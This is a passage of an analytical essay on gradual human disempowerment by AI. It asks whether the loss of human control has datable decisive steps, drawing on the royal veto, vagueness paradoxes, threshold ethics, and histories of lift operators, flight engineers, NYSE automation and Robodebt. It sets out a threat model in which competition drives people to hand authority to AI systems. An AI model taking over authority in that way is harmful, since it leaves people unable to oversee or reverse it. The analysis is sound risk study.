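Another participant objected that the monarchy did not lose this power quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed in 1649. His son regained the throne with more restrictions. James II challenged Parliament again and lost the crown in 1688–89 to William III, who accepted further limits. The French executed Louis XVI. The participant argued that later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what had happened to kings who refused, and concluded that the closest AI parallel would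 be a violent takeover in some countries and a peaceful surrender in the rest, which is nearer to the traditional scenario than to gradual disempowerment.

The royal veto is a good test of the two accounts. A bill passed by Parliament becomes law only when the monarch assents. The settlement of 1689 left this power in place, and William III refused several bills in the 1690s. In March 1708, Queen Anne refused a bill to set up a militia in Scotland after her ministers began to fear that the militia would side with a French invasion. No monarch has refused a bill since, though Parliament has never abolished the power.

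The events of 1649 and 1688–89 are easy to date. So is the last royal veto, in 1708, but the veto must still have worked then. Monarchs lost that power sometime afterwards, and no historian can name the day. Every royal assent since then has a date, and in principle each monarch could have refused. But none of those assents changed who held the authority, so none was a decision event. The rule stayed the same while its effect changed, which political scientists call institutional drift.

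People could also have foreseen that James II might be removed. Members of Parliament had tried to exclude him from the succession several years before he became king. Someone in 1708 might have listed "monarchs stop refusing bills" as a possibility, but would have had no reason to think Anne's refusal would be the last.

The veto also gives an odd result on the third test. Anne's refusal was informative, but in the wrong direction, because a sensible observer would have taken it as evidence that the veto was alive. The evidence that it had died came from years in which nothing happened. Suppose that an observer in 1714, the year Anne died, thought it equally likely that the veto still worked and that it was already dead. Suppose also that a working veto would produce a refusal in one year out of ten. After *n* years without a refusal, the probability that the veto is dead is

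P(dead) = 1 / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

One quiet year raises the observer's estimate from 50% to about 53%. The estimate reaches 74% after ten quiet years and 96% after thirty, though no single year moves it by as much as three percentage points. A model that updated only when somebody acted would have stayed at 50%.

The unused veto doesn't by itself show that royal influence in general had declined. A monarch may stop using a power because he has become weak or because he has other ways of getting the same result. In 1783 George III helped to defeat a bill on the government of India by letting the House of Lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected the bill, so he didn't need to veto it.

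The execution of Charles I was not decisive if the outcome is a permanent loss of royal power, because the monarchy returned in 1660 with its veto intact. The revolution of 1688–89 is a much better candidate. If James II had kept his throne, Parliament might have ended up far weaker, and the later drift might never have started. The participant who stressed the violence is therefore right that a dated conflict can create the conditions in which a power quietly fades. Anne's refusal was not decisive, because if she had signed the militia bill, the last veto would have been one of William's and the power would probably have faded anyway.

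The case also counts against step 1 of the argument, at least for people. No statute created the office of prime minister. Ministers gained control over the royal assent by convention, as monarchs came to follow their advice and everyone came to expect it. But software that acts can't gain access to a bank's payment system by convention, because somebody has to grant it. Software that only advises is in much the same position as the ministers. Anne refused the militia bill on her ministers' advice, and her successors have signed every bill since on ministerial advice.

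## Why might no single step be decisive or harmful?

Every British monarch since 1708 could have refused a bill, yet it is hard to point to one signature that cost the crown its veto. People who expect gradual disempowerment think the handover of work to AI will look similar. They give three reasons, which are easy to run together:

- Each step is beneficial taken alone.
- Each step is too small to matter.
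- If one actor refused to take a step, someone else would take it.

A step can be small, useful, or one that someone else would have taken anyway, without being all three. A defence ministry that lets its drones fire without human approval takes a large and dangerous step, even if a rival would have done the same. A household that lets an AI assistant choose its electricity supplier takes a tiny, useful step that nobody else would have taken for it.

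### Steps that pay

Kulveit and colleagues base two of these claims, benefit and replacement, on competition. They expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at choosing investments, running supply chains and allocating resources. A company that insists on strict human oversight would then fall behind, perhaps until it could no longer compete. States would face the same pressure from rivals in defence, diplomacy and economic planning. They write that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

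Other incentives also favor replacing people with AI. Employers pay taxes on their staff and must follow safety rules for them, but few equivalent taxes or rules apply to AI systems. Firms and students also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, so people become less able to do the work before AI has fully replaced them. Meanwhile, the results may look good, with a growing economy, less crime and better public services. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks the argument is even stronger than *Gradual Disempowerment* claims. He adds that owners will let their AI systems act on their own because this is more efficient, and that owners who refuse will lose to those who allow it.

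The economist Alfred Kahn described how sensible individual choices can add up to a bad result in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", a 1966 article that Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes at length. If a hundred consumers each choose option *x*, the market may combine their choices into a large decision *X*, equal to 100*x*, that they might have voted against if asked. Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers went by car, bus or plane in good weather and relied on the train in bad weather, so the railway did not earn enough in fares to keep running. Each journey was a sensible choice, but nobody asked the travellers whether they wanted to lose the railway.

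The railway company did make a decision on a specific date. Kahn noted that a business's choices are usually larger than its customers' because each one reflects the combined actions of many customers. A bank that closes its last department of human loan officers will also leave a clear record, but by then its borrowers may have spent ten years choosing whichever lender answered instantly.

A step's profitability does not affect whether anyone can date it, but it does make the step easier to foresee, since an analyst can work out who saves money. A predictable step provides little new information when it happens. Suppose an analyst gives a sector a 10% chance of permanently losing human control and is 95% sure that a certain company will drop its human sign-off. If a refusal to drop it would lower her estimate to 5%, the expected removal can raise it only to about 10.3%. The refusal would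 be more informative, but she would miss it if she logged only removals. None of this shows whether the step is decisive, because profitable steps can matter a great deal or not at all.

### Steps too small to notice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces an ancient form of the claim about size to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't; if two don't, three don't; and so on, until a million grains don't make a heap. Every premise looks true, but the conclusion is plainly false. The version for AI starts with a country whose people check every automated decision and are therefore in control. Dropping any one check cannot make them lose control, so they must still be in control after dropping the last.

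Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the argument contains a mistake, though they disagree about where. According to the epistemic theory, "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover, so one of the premises is false. Supervaluationists hold that the word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and that each makes some premise false, though not always the same one. On either view, the argument gives no reason to think a country can drop all its checks and stay in control.

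The philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) turns the paradox into a problem about what to do. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one and receive $10,000. He may never turn it back, although at the start of each week he can briefly try other settings, so he knows what lies ahead. Each week he seems to have a good reason to turn the dial up, but if he keeps doing so, he will end up in such pain that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to zero.

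He would take about 19 years to reach the top and earn $10 million. His bank statements would list a thousand dated payments, even though nobody could say in which week the bargain went from good to bad. Similarly, even if the line between having and losing human control is blurred, the minutes of each meeting where people gave some of it up can still have an exact date.

The man can also foresee every step. But refusing to turn the dial in week 300 only delays him by a week if he turns it in week 301. Quinn argued that the man should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. The plan then averts the outcome, and it is not one of the thousand steps. This helps the critics of gradual disempowerment, because adopting a plan is an act that someone performs on a particular date. A hospital could similarly decide at the outset that a doctor will always sign for sedatives.

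The self-torturer has no rivals, so he needs nobody else's agreement to stop. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), described a case that spreads the steps over many people. A thousand torturers each press a button that turns a dial once on each of a thousand victims. The victims end up in severe pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. The New Statesman compares them with torturers who each turn one victim's dial a thousand times, and imagines a barrister trying to prosecute both groups. The barrister can point to what each torturer in the second group did to his own victim, but this argument fails against Parfit's torturers, even though their victims suffer exactly as much. One of Parfit's torturers who adopts a stopping rule also achieves very little unless the others join him, so his position is much closer than the self-torturer's to that of a company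 among competitors.

### A small chance of the whole loss

The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks it is a mistake to say that such acts make no difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order of 25 birds. On average, each purchase therefore adds one chicken:

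1/25 × 25 = 1

The same reasoning applies to removing human approval. Imagine 100 government agencies that each have one sign-off left, and suppose that one of the 100 removals would take the country past the point of no return, but nobody knows which. Each removal then carries a 1 in 100 chance of the whole loss. If *n* removals bring total benefits *g* and a total loss *B*, the average value of a removal is

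g/n − B/n

The average removal has a negative expected value whenever the total loss is larger than the total benefits. If each of 100 agencies saves £2 million and the country would pay £1 billion to avoid losing control, an average removal gains £2 million and costs £10 million in expected loss. Each of the 100 removals is harmful in expectation, though 99 of them may turn out to have done no harm.

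These invented figures also show how a harmful step can benefit the agency that takes it. If the agencies share any loss equally, an agency that drops its sign-off bears only £100,000 of the expected cost. It gains £1.9 million overall and leaves £9.9 million of expected loss to the other 99. The step is "beneficial taken alone" only in the agency's own accounts, since the country as a whole can expect a net loss. In a market, a company that took the other £9.9 million into account would have higher costs than a rival that ignored it. This is why the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe can drive people towards an outcome that none of them wants.

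Kagan then makes the correction that a purchase is decisive, meaning that it changes the butcher's order, only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. In that case, any one customer could have prevented the last crate by staying at home. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, he orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if he had sold 66. Even the customer who bought the 50th chicken made no difference, because without that purchase the next customer would have bought the 50th.

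The removal that takes the country past the point of no return may not decide the outcome. If the 60th removal does this and 20 more follow, the agency responsible for the 60th was not decisive. But if the removals stop at 60, all 60 agencies were decisive. A historian who identified the 60th removal as the crossing point would still have to find out whether more followed.

After this correction, the chance is still 1 in 100 if the line is equally likely to lie at any number from 1 to 100. However many sign-offs the other agencies drop, dropping one more has that chance of making the difference. This figure is a probability, not a share of the blame. Kagan rejects charging each member of a group with an equal part of the damage, which is one of several formulas for dividing up responsibility.

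### When the chances are unequal

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), Mark Budolfson argues that people usually know too much to reasonably assume that every act has an equal chance of crossing a threshold. He describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. The expected effect of buying a shirt is practically zero because sales never come near 18,000, yet Kagan's reasoning would give each customer a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, or one shirt on average. Real supply chains also have slack. For instance, shops sell some of their unsold meat to dog-food plants, which absorbs small changes in demand before they reach a farm.

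According to Budolfson, the chance of making a difference depends mostly on how far the situation is from the tipping point. In the example of the 100 agencies, suppose the 60th removal is the point of no return, and each of the other 99 agencies independently drops its sign-off with the same probability. One more removal decides the outcome only if exactly 59 of the others have dropped theirs.

| Chance that each other agency drops its sign-off | Chance that one more removal is decisive |
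|---|---|
| 30% | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 50% | 1.3% |
| 60% | 8.1% |
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 90% | Less than 1 in a billion |

At 30% the country is almost certainly safe whatever this agency does, and at 90% it is almost certainly lost. Near 60%, a removal is eight times as dangerous as it would be by Kagan's figure.

To use the table, an analyst has to know which row applies to her. If she has no idea, and treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the chance that one more removal is decisive is exactly 1 in 100. Kagan's figure is therefore right for someone who knows nothing about the other agencies, and Budolfson's objection gets stronger as she learns more. Richard's customers have years of sales figures. Nobody has comparable data on the loss of human control, or knows whether the line is at 60, so it is defensible to start by assuming equal chances. But that assumption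 is a poor basis for a final answer, because even rough evidence about what other agencies are doing could change the result by a factor of thousands.

### When there is no sharp line

Both calculations assume a threshold, and the philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that there always is one. In her 2011 reply to Kagan, she discussed a village where each angler takes one fish too many and the fish population eventually cannot replenish itself. There may be no exact number of fish at which this happens, and if there isn't, no particular fish could have been the trigger. In a later summary of her research, *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), Nefsky says that some acts have no chance of making a difference and that others have a chance too small to matter in practice.

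Richard Yetter Chappell answered in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that the word "healthy" is vague but the state of the fish population is definite. Near the blurred boundary of "healthy", each missing fish, or every few, leaves the population slightly less able to recover. On this view, a small certain harm replaces a small chance of a large one, and the average harm can be about the same.

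Chappell's reply suits gradual disempowerment fairly well. "The country has lost control of its benefits system" is vague, but the time staff would need to resume payments by hand is a definite quantity. If one removal lengthens that time from nine days to ten, people are worse off, whether or not this counts as losing control. The removal can also be informative, as one more sign of where things are heading. It is much harder to call it decisive, because a decisive step determines whether one particular outcome comes about, and here there is a long series of slightly different outcomes.

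Kagan also argues that some step must make a noticeable difference. A victim asked "are you in pain?" says no when the torture machine is off and yes when it is at full power. Somewhere in between, the answer has to change, or at least become more hesitant. The argument works for pain because people can report how they feel. But people might keep saying they are in charge long after that has stopped being true, so their answers need not change at any step.

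Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of this kind, but that the threshold need not be perceptible. This is a serious problem in Kagan's torture case, because only pain that the victim can feel seems to matter. It is less serious for human control, since people can lose influence without feeling anything. Still, a forecaster gains little from a threshold she cannot observe. Mowshowitz accepts that the irrecoverable loss of control is probably at least partly a continuum, but still finds it useful to speak of a point after which people have no plausible way back.

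Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Voters in a national election usually know that one ballot won't decide the result, but still see theirs as progress towards electing their candidate. In the same way, a hospital that keeps requiring its doctors' signatures might help to preserve human control even though it could not save or lose it alone. Nefsky thinks people have a duty to do such things often enough, rather than on every occasion. If she is right, a step can matter morally even when it isn't decisive. A risk modeller would still want to know how much the step changes the odds.

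### Steps that someone else would take

These calculations all assume that when one actor refuses, there is one fewer removal. Competition can make this false. An insurer that still requires a claims handler's approval may lose its customers to a faster rival, whose software then settles the same claims. If the chance of this is 90%, a removal that would otherwise add a 1 in 100 chance of the whole loss adds only 1 in 1,000, and if it is certain, the removal adds nothing.

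Chappell accepts in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that when everyone else is sure to cause the harm whatever one person does, that person's refusal achieves nothing and the others are to blame. Kagan likewise allows that a shopper who knows for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day does no harm by buying the 67th.

Such certainty is rare, and "someone else would do it" is a convenient belief for a company. The claim also applies to only one company at a time. If a regulator required every insurer to keep the approval, customers would have no faster rival to move to, at least within the country. Refusing to drop the approval could then be decisive, even if it would be pointless for any insurer acting alone.

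Replacement has little effect on the other tests. Each insurer still removes the approval on a particular date. It becomes easier to foresee that some insurer will remove the approval, but harder to foresee which will do so first. A removal can also be highly informative, because it is evidence of the pressure on all the insurers.

Suppose an analyst thinks competition in the sector is equally likely to be strong or weak. Under strong competition, a given insurer has a 90% chance of dropping its approval this year, and the sector has a 40% chance of eventually losing human control over claims. Under weak competition, the figures are 30% and 4%. Before she learns what the insurer has done, her estimate of the sector's chance of losing control is 22%. If the insurer drops the approval, she considers strong competition more likely and raises her estimate to 31%. If it keeps the approval by choice,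 she lowers her estimate to 8.5%.

Now suppose instead that a court orders this insurer to keep its approval, and that a rival is certain to take the customers it loses. The order does not change how strong competition is, so her estimate stays at 22%. She should watch the insurer closely because its choice, if made freely, will move her estimate by at least 9 percentage points, but forcing that choice would not make the sector any safer.

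## When machines replaced human operators in the past, was there a decision to point to?

How much a single refusal achieves depends on how much competition there is and who can overrule whom. Past cases offer some evidence. Machines have already taken over work from lift operators, flight engineers, stock exchange floor traders and benefits staff. For each group, a historian can ask which task was the last to need a person, what act ended that need, who performed it, how far practice had already changed by then, and whether anyone could have reversed the act.

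None of the four cases involved modern AI or put human control of a whole society at risk. The outcome to test each step against is therefore only that the machine ended up doing the work without the person.

### Lift operators

An early lift operator drove the car, stopped it level with the floor and worked the doors. Engineers automated these tasks one at a time. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* recounts that by the early 1900s, passengers in some private houses and small apartment buildings ran lifts themselves by push button. These lifts were slow and answered only one call at a time, so they were little use in a busy building. In the next part of that history, the architectural historian Lee Gray describes a system that engineers at the manufacturer Otis completed in 1925, which picked up passengers in order as the car went up or down. Otis offered one version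 for passengers to run themselves and another, for buildings that seemed to need an operator, in which the car stopped itself and opened its own doors. The operator closed them with a lever, and the car then carried on by itself.

Closing the doors was therefore nearly the last task in a busy lift that needed a person. Automatic doors date from 1948, and the first operatorless lift in an office building, in Dallas, dates from 1950, according to the engineer Stephen Nichols's *The Evolution of Elevators*, as quoted by The Health Care Blog.

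People usually trace the disappearance of elevator operators to a single cause, a strike. According to *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015), New York's operators went on strike in 1945, which kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes. Building owners demanded a change, and manufacturers then tried to reassure nervous passengers with a soothing recorded voice, a big red stop button, and advertisements showing children and grandmothers. If this story is right, an analyst could draw an event tree that starts with the strike.

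The story that the 1945 strike led New York to replace its lift operators with automatic lifts is probably wrong. On the fifth day of the strike, the War Labor Board persuaded both sides to accept arbitration, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945). Five years later New York still had 35,000 operators, according to a union president quoted in a November 1963 news report, which is reprinted in Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). In *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*, Miller (2026) admits that he told the strike story himself before he looked into it. He now says that 25 years passed between the first lift that could run itself and the first office tower that used one, and that several ordinary forces ended the delay. The strike may have made some owners keener to buy automatic lifts, but it was not a decision event because it didn't transfer authority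 over any lift.

Building codes don't give an obvious date for the change either. A code could require a competent operator in passenger lifts but exempt fully automatic ones. Owners then avoided the requirement by installing automatic lifts, and the rule covered fewer lifts each year without any official changing it.

New York rewrote one rule that depended on operators. Its 1911 building code limited lifts to 700 feet a minute, a speed based on what a human operator could handle. The Empire State Building's architects wanted 1,200. According to ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*, Otis installed lifts that could exceed the limit, ran them at 700, and planned to speed up 54 of them once the city revised its code, in late 1931 at the earliest. The revision let automatic controls replace operators' reflexes, but the building still employed 100 operators in 1963.

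Owners made most of the decisions building by building, for commercial reasons. TIME's *Goods & Services* reported that an Otis self-service system for a busy office building cost only 2½% more to install than operator-run lifts. In 1963 the managers of the Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts, dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years. New York had about 10,000 operators left by then, after losing an average of 1,900 a year since 1950, so those 65 jobs equalled about twelve days of the citywide decline.

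Tenants in rent-controlled apartments could resist losing their lift operators, because a landlord who cut an essential service had to cut the rent too. In the New York Appellate Division's *Jerlan Holding Corp. v. McGoldrick* (1953), a landlord wanted to convert the lift in a fifteen-storey building to self-service. The state rent commission agreed on condition that he either put an attendant in the lobby around the clock or accept lower rents. The court upheld this condition because the operators had incidentally kept an eye on who came in, even though the attendant's wages might use up everything the landlord saved. Nobody had hired the operators as guards, and people noticed this part of their work only when someone proposed to remove them.

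In the New York Supreme Court case *Katz 737 Corp. v. Weaver* (1957), the rent administrator had set ten conditions for automating the lifts in a Park Avenue building. The landlord challenged two of them. The court upheld the requirement for an extra lobby attendant but struck down one for floor indicators costing almost $4,000. In *Efef Associates, Inc. v. McGoldrick*, a landlord had to keep employing operators in lifts that were already self-service, because it had obtained a rent increase on the understanding that they would stay. The state housing agency was still ruling on such conversions in 2001, when it allowed one with a doorman watching the lifts on camera, according to Landlord v. Tenant's *Landlord Can Switch to Automatic Elevators*.

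Each lift's conversion to automatic operation had a date and an owner who ordered it. The *Efef* case shows that an operator could stay in, or return to, a lift that no longer needed one, so an owner could reverse the conversion at the cost of some wages. But an owner who refused to convert kept operators in only one building. Critics of gradual disempowerment can fairly say that the whole change consisted of decisions, though changing any one of them would have done very little to keep operators across a city.

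### The third seat in the cockpit

Flight engineers lost their place in the cockpit after a much more public dispute. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) includes a chronology from 1931 to 1981. In 1947, after a series of accidents to four-engine airliners, US regulators held hearings on whether cockpits needed a third crew member. The pilots' union argued that they did, citing traffic, radio work and the complexity of the aircraft. Most manufacturers and airlines disagreed because the engineer's old duties, such as repairs at remote airfields, had disappeared on domestic routes. In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board sided with the pilots and required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified for take-off at more than 80,000 pounds.

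In April 1965, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended this requirement for aircraft certified after the start of 1964. It replaced the weight limit with a judgement about workload, in which a manufacturer had to show that its proposed crew could fly the aircraft safely. The FAA then certified the DC-9 for two people that year and the Boeing 737 for two in 1967.

Dropping the weight rule in 1965 was an identifiable FAA decision, but it removed only one of the things keeping a third person in the cockpit. Union contracts were another. In 1970 federal arbitrators required United Air Lines to fly its 737s with a crew of three for the length of a contract, and Western, Wien and Frontier followed. An arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to fly with two in 1971 because it operated in fair weather and light traffic, but a 1973 arbitrator kept three at Wien. Frontier's pilots gave up the third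 seat in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company tried to remove it, and a presidential board settled the dispute in the company's favour two years later. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* notes that United flew its 737s with three until 1981, sixteen years after the FAA dropped the rule.

By then the main dispute was about the next generation of airliners. The FAA had certified the DC-9-80 for two people in August 1980, over the pilots' union's strong objections. President Reagan appointed the three-member task force in March 1981, after a deal that, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, averted a walkout by pilots. After holding ten days of public hearings and observing flights from dozens of cockpits, McLucas and colleagues unanimously concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely. They expected the same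 of the planned Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, and wrote that safety did not justify adding a third person.

The task force had no power to certify anything, though people often treat its July 1981 report as the moment when the flight engineer's job ended. In 1980, two-crew aircraft already made up about 24% of the scheduled US airline fleet and 42% of its passenger departures. Habit also seems to have shaped opinion. The task force found that pilots used to two-person crews thought they were as safe as three-person crews, while pilots used to three-person crews doubted it. If so, every year of two-crew flying probably weakened the resistance to more of it.

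The report was still highly informative, because manufacturers had been preparing for either answer. Key.Aero reports that the launch customer, Eastern Air Lines, nearly took the 757 with three cockpit seats, and FlightLogic says that Boeing had to rebuild the cockpits of about thirty 767s that it had started building for three-person crews. These conversions also show how the change became harder to reverse. An airline could add a third person to an early 737 by using a spare seat. Once manufacturers stopped building an engineer's station and airlines stopped training engineers, a regulator who wanted engineers back would have had to wait for new cockpits to be built and new engineers to be trained.

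It is harder to say whether any step was decisive. The 757 and 767 are far heavier than 80,000 pounds, so someone had to repeal the weight rule before airlines could fly them with two pilots. But if the FAA had kept the rule in 1965, airlines would have had the same reason to challenge it in 1970 or 1975, with better automation to support their case. The repeal probably determined when the engineers left, and perhaps which aircraft they left first.

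The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recently considered a further reduction in cockpit crew. It planned a rule that would let one pilot fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other rested, and studied flights with a single pilot throughout. It set out terms of reference in *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*. Dutch and German research centres assessed the hazards, and *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the results. In June 2025, EASA concluded that one pilot could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as two in current cockpits (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*, 2025).

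EASA wants better systems before it reconsiders single-pilot operations, including automatic monitoring of the pilot's health and workload, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) describes the pause as temporary and says Airbus will probably continue its research.

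EASA had put this step on a published plan, so an analyst could have listed it years ahead, but it didn't happen. An analyst who foresaw the step could still have given it the wrong probability. The European pause also supports the critics, because EASA's refusal binds every airline it regulates, much as a rule for all insurers would bind every insurer.

### A stock exchange that switched one share at a time

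Until late 2006, most orders at the New York Stock Exchange went through a specialist, a floor trader who ran the auction in particular stocks. The exchange's new Hybrid Market let software execute these orders directly. Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, found that the time to execute a market order (an order to trade immediately at the best available price) fell from 10 seconds to less than one.

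Software could already execute some orders before Hybrid. Investors needed a special code to get automatic execution, and Hybrid made it the default, according to a passage from Hendershott and Moulton's paper quoted on a traders' forum in *Execution speed on the NYSE hybrid* (2013). The exchange had also replaced specialists' manual price quotes with automatic ones in 2003. Much of the specialist's work had therefore moved to machines by the time Hybrid began.

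The exchange wrote the Hybrid rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved them in March 2006. The exchange then switched its stocks over on different dates, which made the change unusually easy to study. An economist can separate the effect of automation from that of, say, an interest-rate scare in the same week by comparing stocks that have switched with stocks that are still waiting. If the cost of trading rises by 10% for a switched stock and by 4% for the others over the same days, the 4% presumably comes from the scare, and she attributes the remaining 6 percentage points to Hybrid.

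Hendershott and Moulton used this staggered introduction to measure how Hybrid affected the cost of trading immediately and how closely prices followed information about a company's value. The cost of trading immediately is the gap between the price at which an investor can buy at once and the price at which she can sell. This gap widened under Hybrid. Traders who offer to buy or sell at a fixed price risk dealing with someone who has fresher information, and they charged more because that risk grew. But prices followed information about a company's value more closely, because they contained less random noise.

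Automation doesn't always raise trading costs, even on the same exchange. The exchange also introduced automatic quotes stock by stock in 2003, and *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity* found that the change narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies. An analyst relying on that result would have wrongly expected the 2006 change to lower costs too.

Comparing switched and unswitched stocks removes anything that affects both groups, including effects of Hybrid itself. If experienced traders left the floor because they could see Hybrid coming, trading might have become more expensive in every stock, including those still waiting to switch. Part of the 4% in the example above would then be an effect of Hybrid, but the comparison would exclude it. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, a 2007 conference paper, found some effects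 of this kind. As activity on the floor fell, trading costs and short-lived price swings rose, and the people who remained cooperated less. This weakness matters a good deal for gradual disempowerment because Kulveit and colleagues expect the worst damage from AI to come through such shared effects, which spread beyond the place where somebody made the change.

The exchange also designed its software to return control to people. When a stock's price moved too quickly in either direction, the software stopped executing orders automatically and returned the stock to the auction on the floor. Just after the launch, automatic execution was available about 99% of the time. The specialists had authority in the remaining 1%, when their judgement was most likely to be useful. Beunza and Millo (2015), in *Blended Automation*, studied the exchange from 2003 to 2012 and argue that it automated while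 preserving the social structure of its market. Their analysis of the 2010 Flash Crash suggests that this made the exchange more resilient.

If the exchange had refused to automate, American share trading would probably have been automated anyway. Electronic rivals were already competing for its business, and a federal rule adopted in 2005 allowed trades to bypass an exchange's quotes unless traders could reach them automatically. The exchange had more control over how much of its trading floor survived the change. A different design might have eliminated its specialists, or kept more of them but lost customers.

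### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The software needed little more than simple arithmetic. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with what the person had reported while on benefits.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight she received benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department invited people to disprove such discrepancies and demanded repayment from those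 who couldn't. Previously, staff had looked into mismatches before the department raised a debt. Under the scheme, the recipient was the last person who could stop the calculation from becoming a debt, and might need payslips from five years earlier to do so.

Many people had a chance to stop the Robodebt scheme, and investigators later identified most of them. The Department of Human Services described the scheme in an internal minute in June 2014 without mentioning any legal obstacle, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. In November, lawyers advised the separate Department of Social Services that the proposed income averaging "did not accord with legislation". A January 2015 brief to the human services minister mentioned that the law might need to change. On 20 February, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, authorised further work on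 the proposal, and on 25 March a Cabinet committee approved it as part of the budget.

The committee's approval is easy to date, but its members had incomplete information about what they were approving. The scheme was part of one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio. The Royal Commission into the scheme later found that the document before the committee mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal objections. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the other department while they prepared the submission. It cleared Morrison and three others of corrupt conduct. So the committee authorised the department to run the scheme without making an informed decision that an average could prove a debt.

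Even the handover to software happened in stages. Services Australia, the agency that now runs the benefits system, dates the pilot to early 2015, and the first program on its list has "Manual Intervention" in its name. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the online version started later that year. Staff seem to have done part of the early process by hand, using the arithmetic that software later applied on a much larger scale.

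The scheme then continued despite several chances to end it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members struck down the use of averaging in many individual cases, but the department carried on. In January 2017, after heavy public criticism, it paused the online system to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and in April found it consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, an official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry. After the Ombudsman's finding, the department resumed the scheme and ran it until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law.

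By then the government had recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to SBS, or about $1,900 each. It stopped relying on averages alone and promised refunds. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) adds that in 2020 the government settled a class action, cut all debts based on averaging to zero, and apologised through Morrison, by then prime minister. The authority and the money could be recovered, but other losses could not. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

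Of the four cases, Robodebt gives the critics their best evidence. If officials had passed on the 2014 advice and acted on it, or if the committee had refused in March 2015, the scheme would probably not have started that year. An honest answer to the Ombudsman in 2017 could have ended it more than two years early. These actions would have worked largely because the department had no competitor ready to send out the same debts. A building owner who kept his lift operators, by contrast, had thousands of neighbours who might still replace theirs.

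The case also fits the language of risk models fairly well. An analyst in late 2014 could have drawn an event tree with branches for legal advice, ministerial approval, appeals and outside review. The branches weren't independent, though, because officials who had kept the legal problem out of the Cabinet document had a reason to keep it from the Ombudsman too.

### Which handovers leave records

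These four cases don't establish that most handovers of authority contain a decision that somebody can find. Historians can study them because they left records, and a handover by recorded decision is much more likely to leave some. The Australian scheme had become a scandal, so investigators obtained over 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The FAA published *The third man* (Komons, 1987), a history of the crew dispute, after decades of strikes and hearings. The New York exchange recorded when each stock switched because it needed to tell traders.

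The lifts show the same bias within a single case. Court rulings survive from rent-controlled apartments, where landlords needed the state's permission to convert to automatic lifts. Office landlords did not need a rent commission's permission. Someone who read only the rulings might think New York gave up its lift operators through a series of official orders, each with conditions attached.

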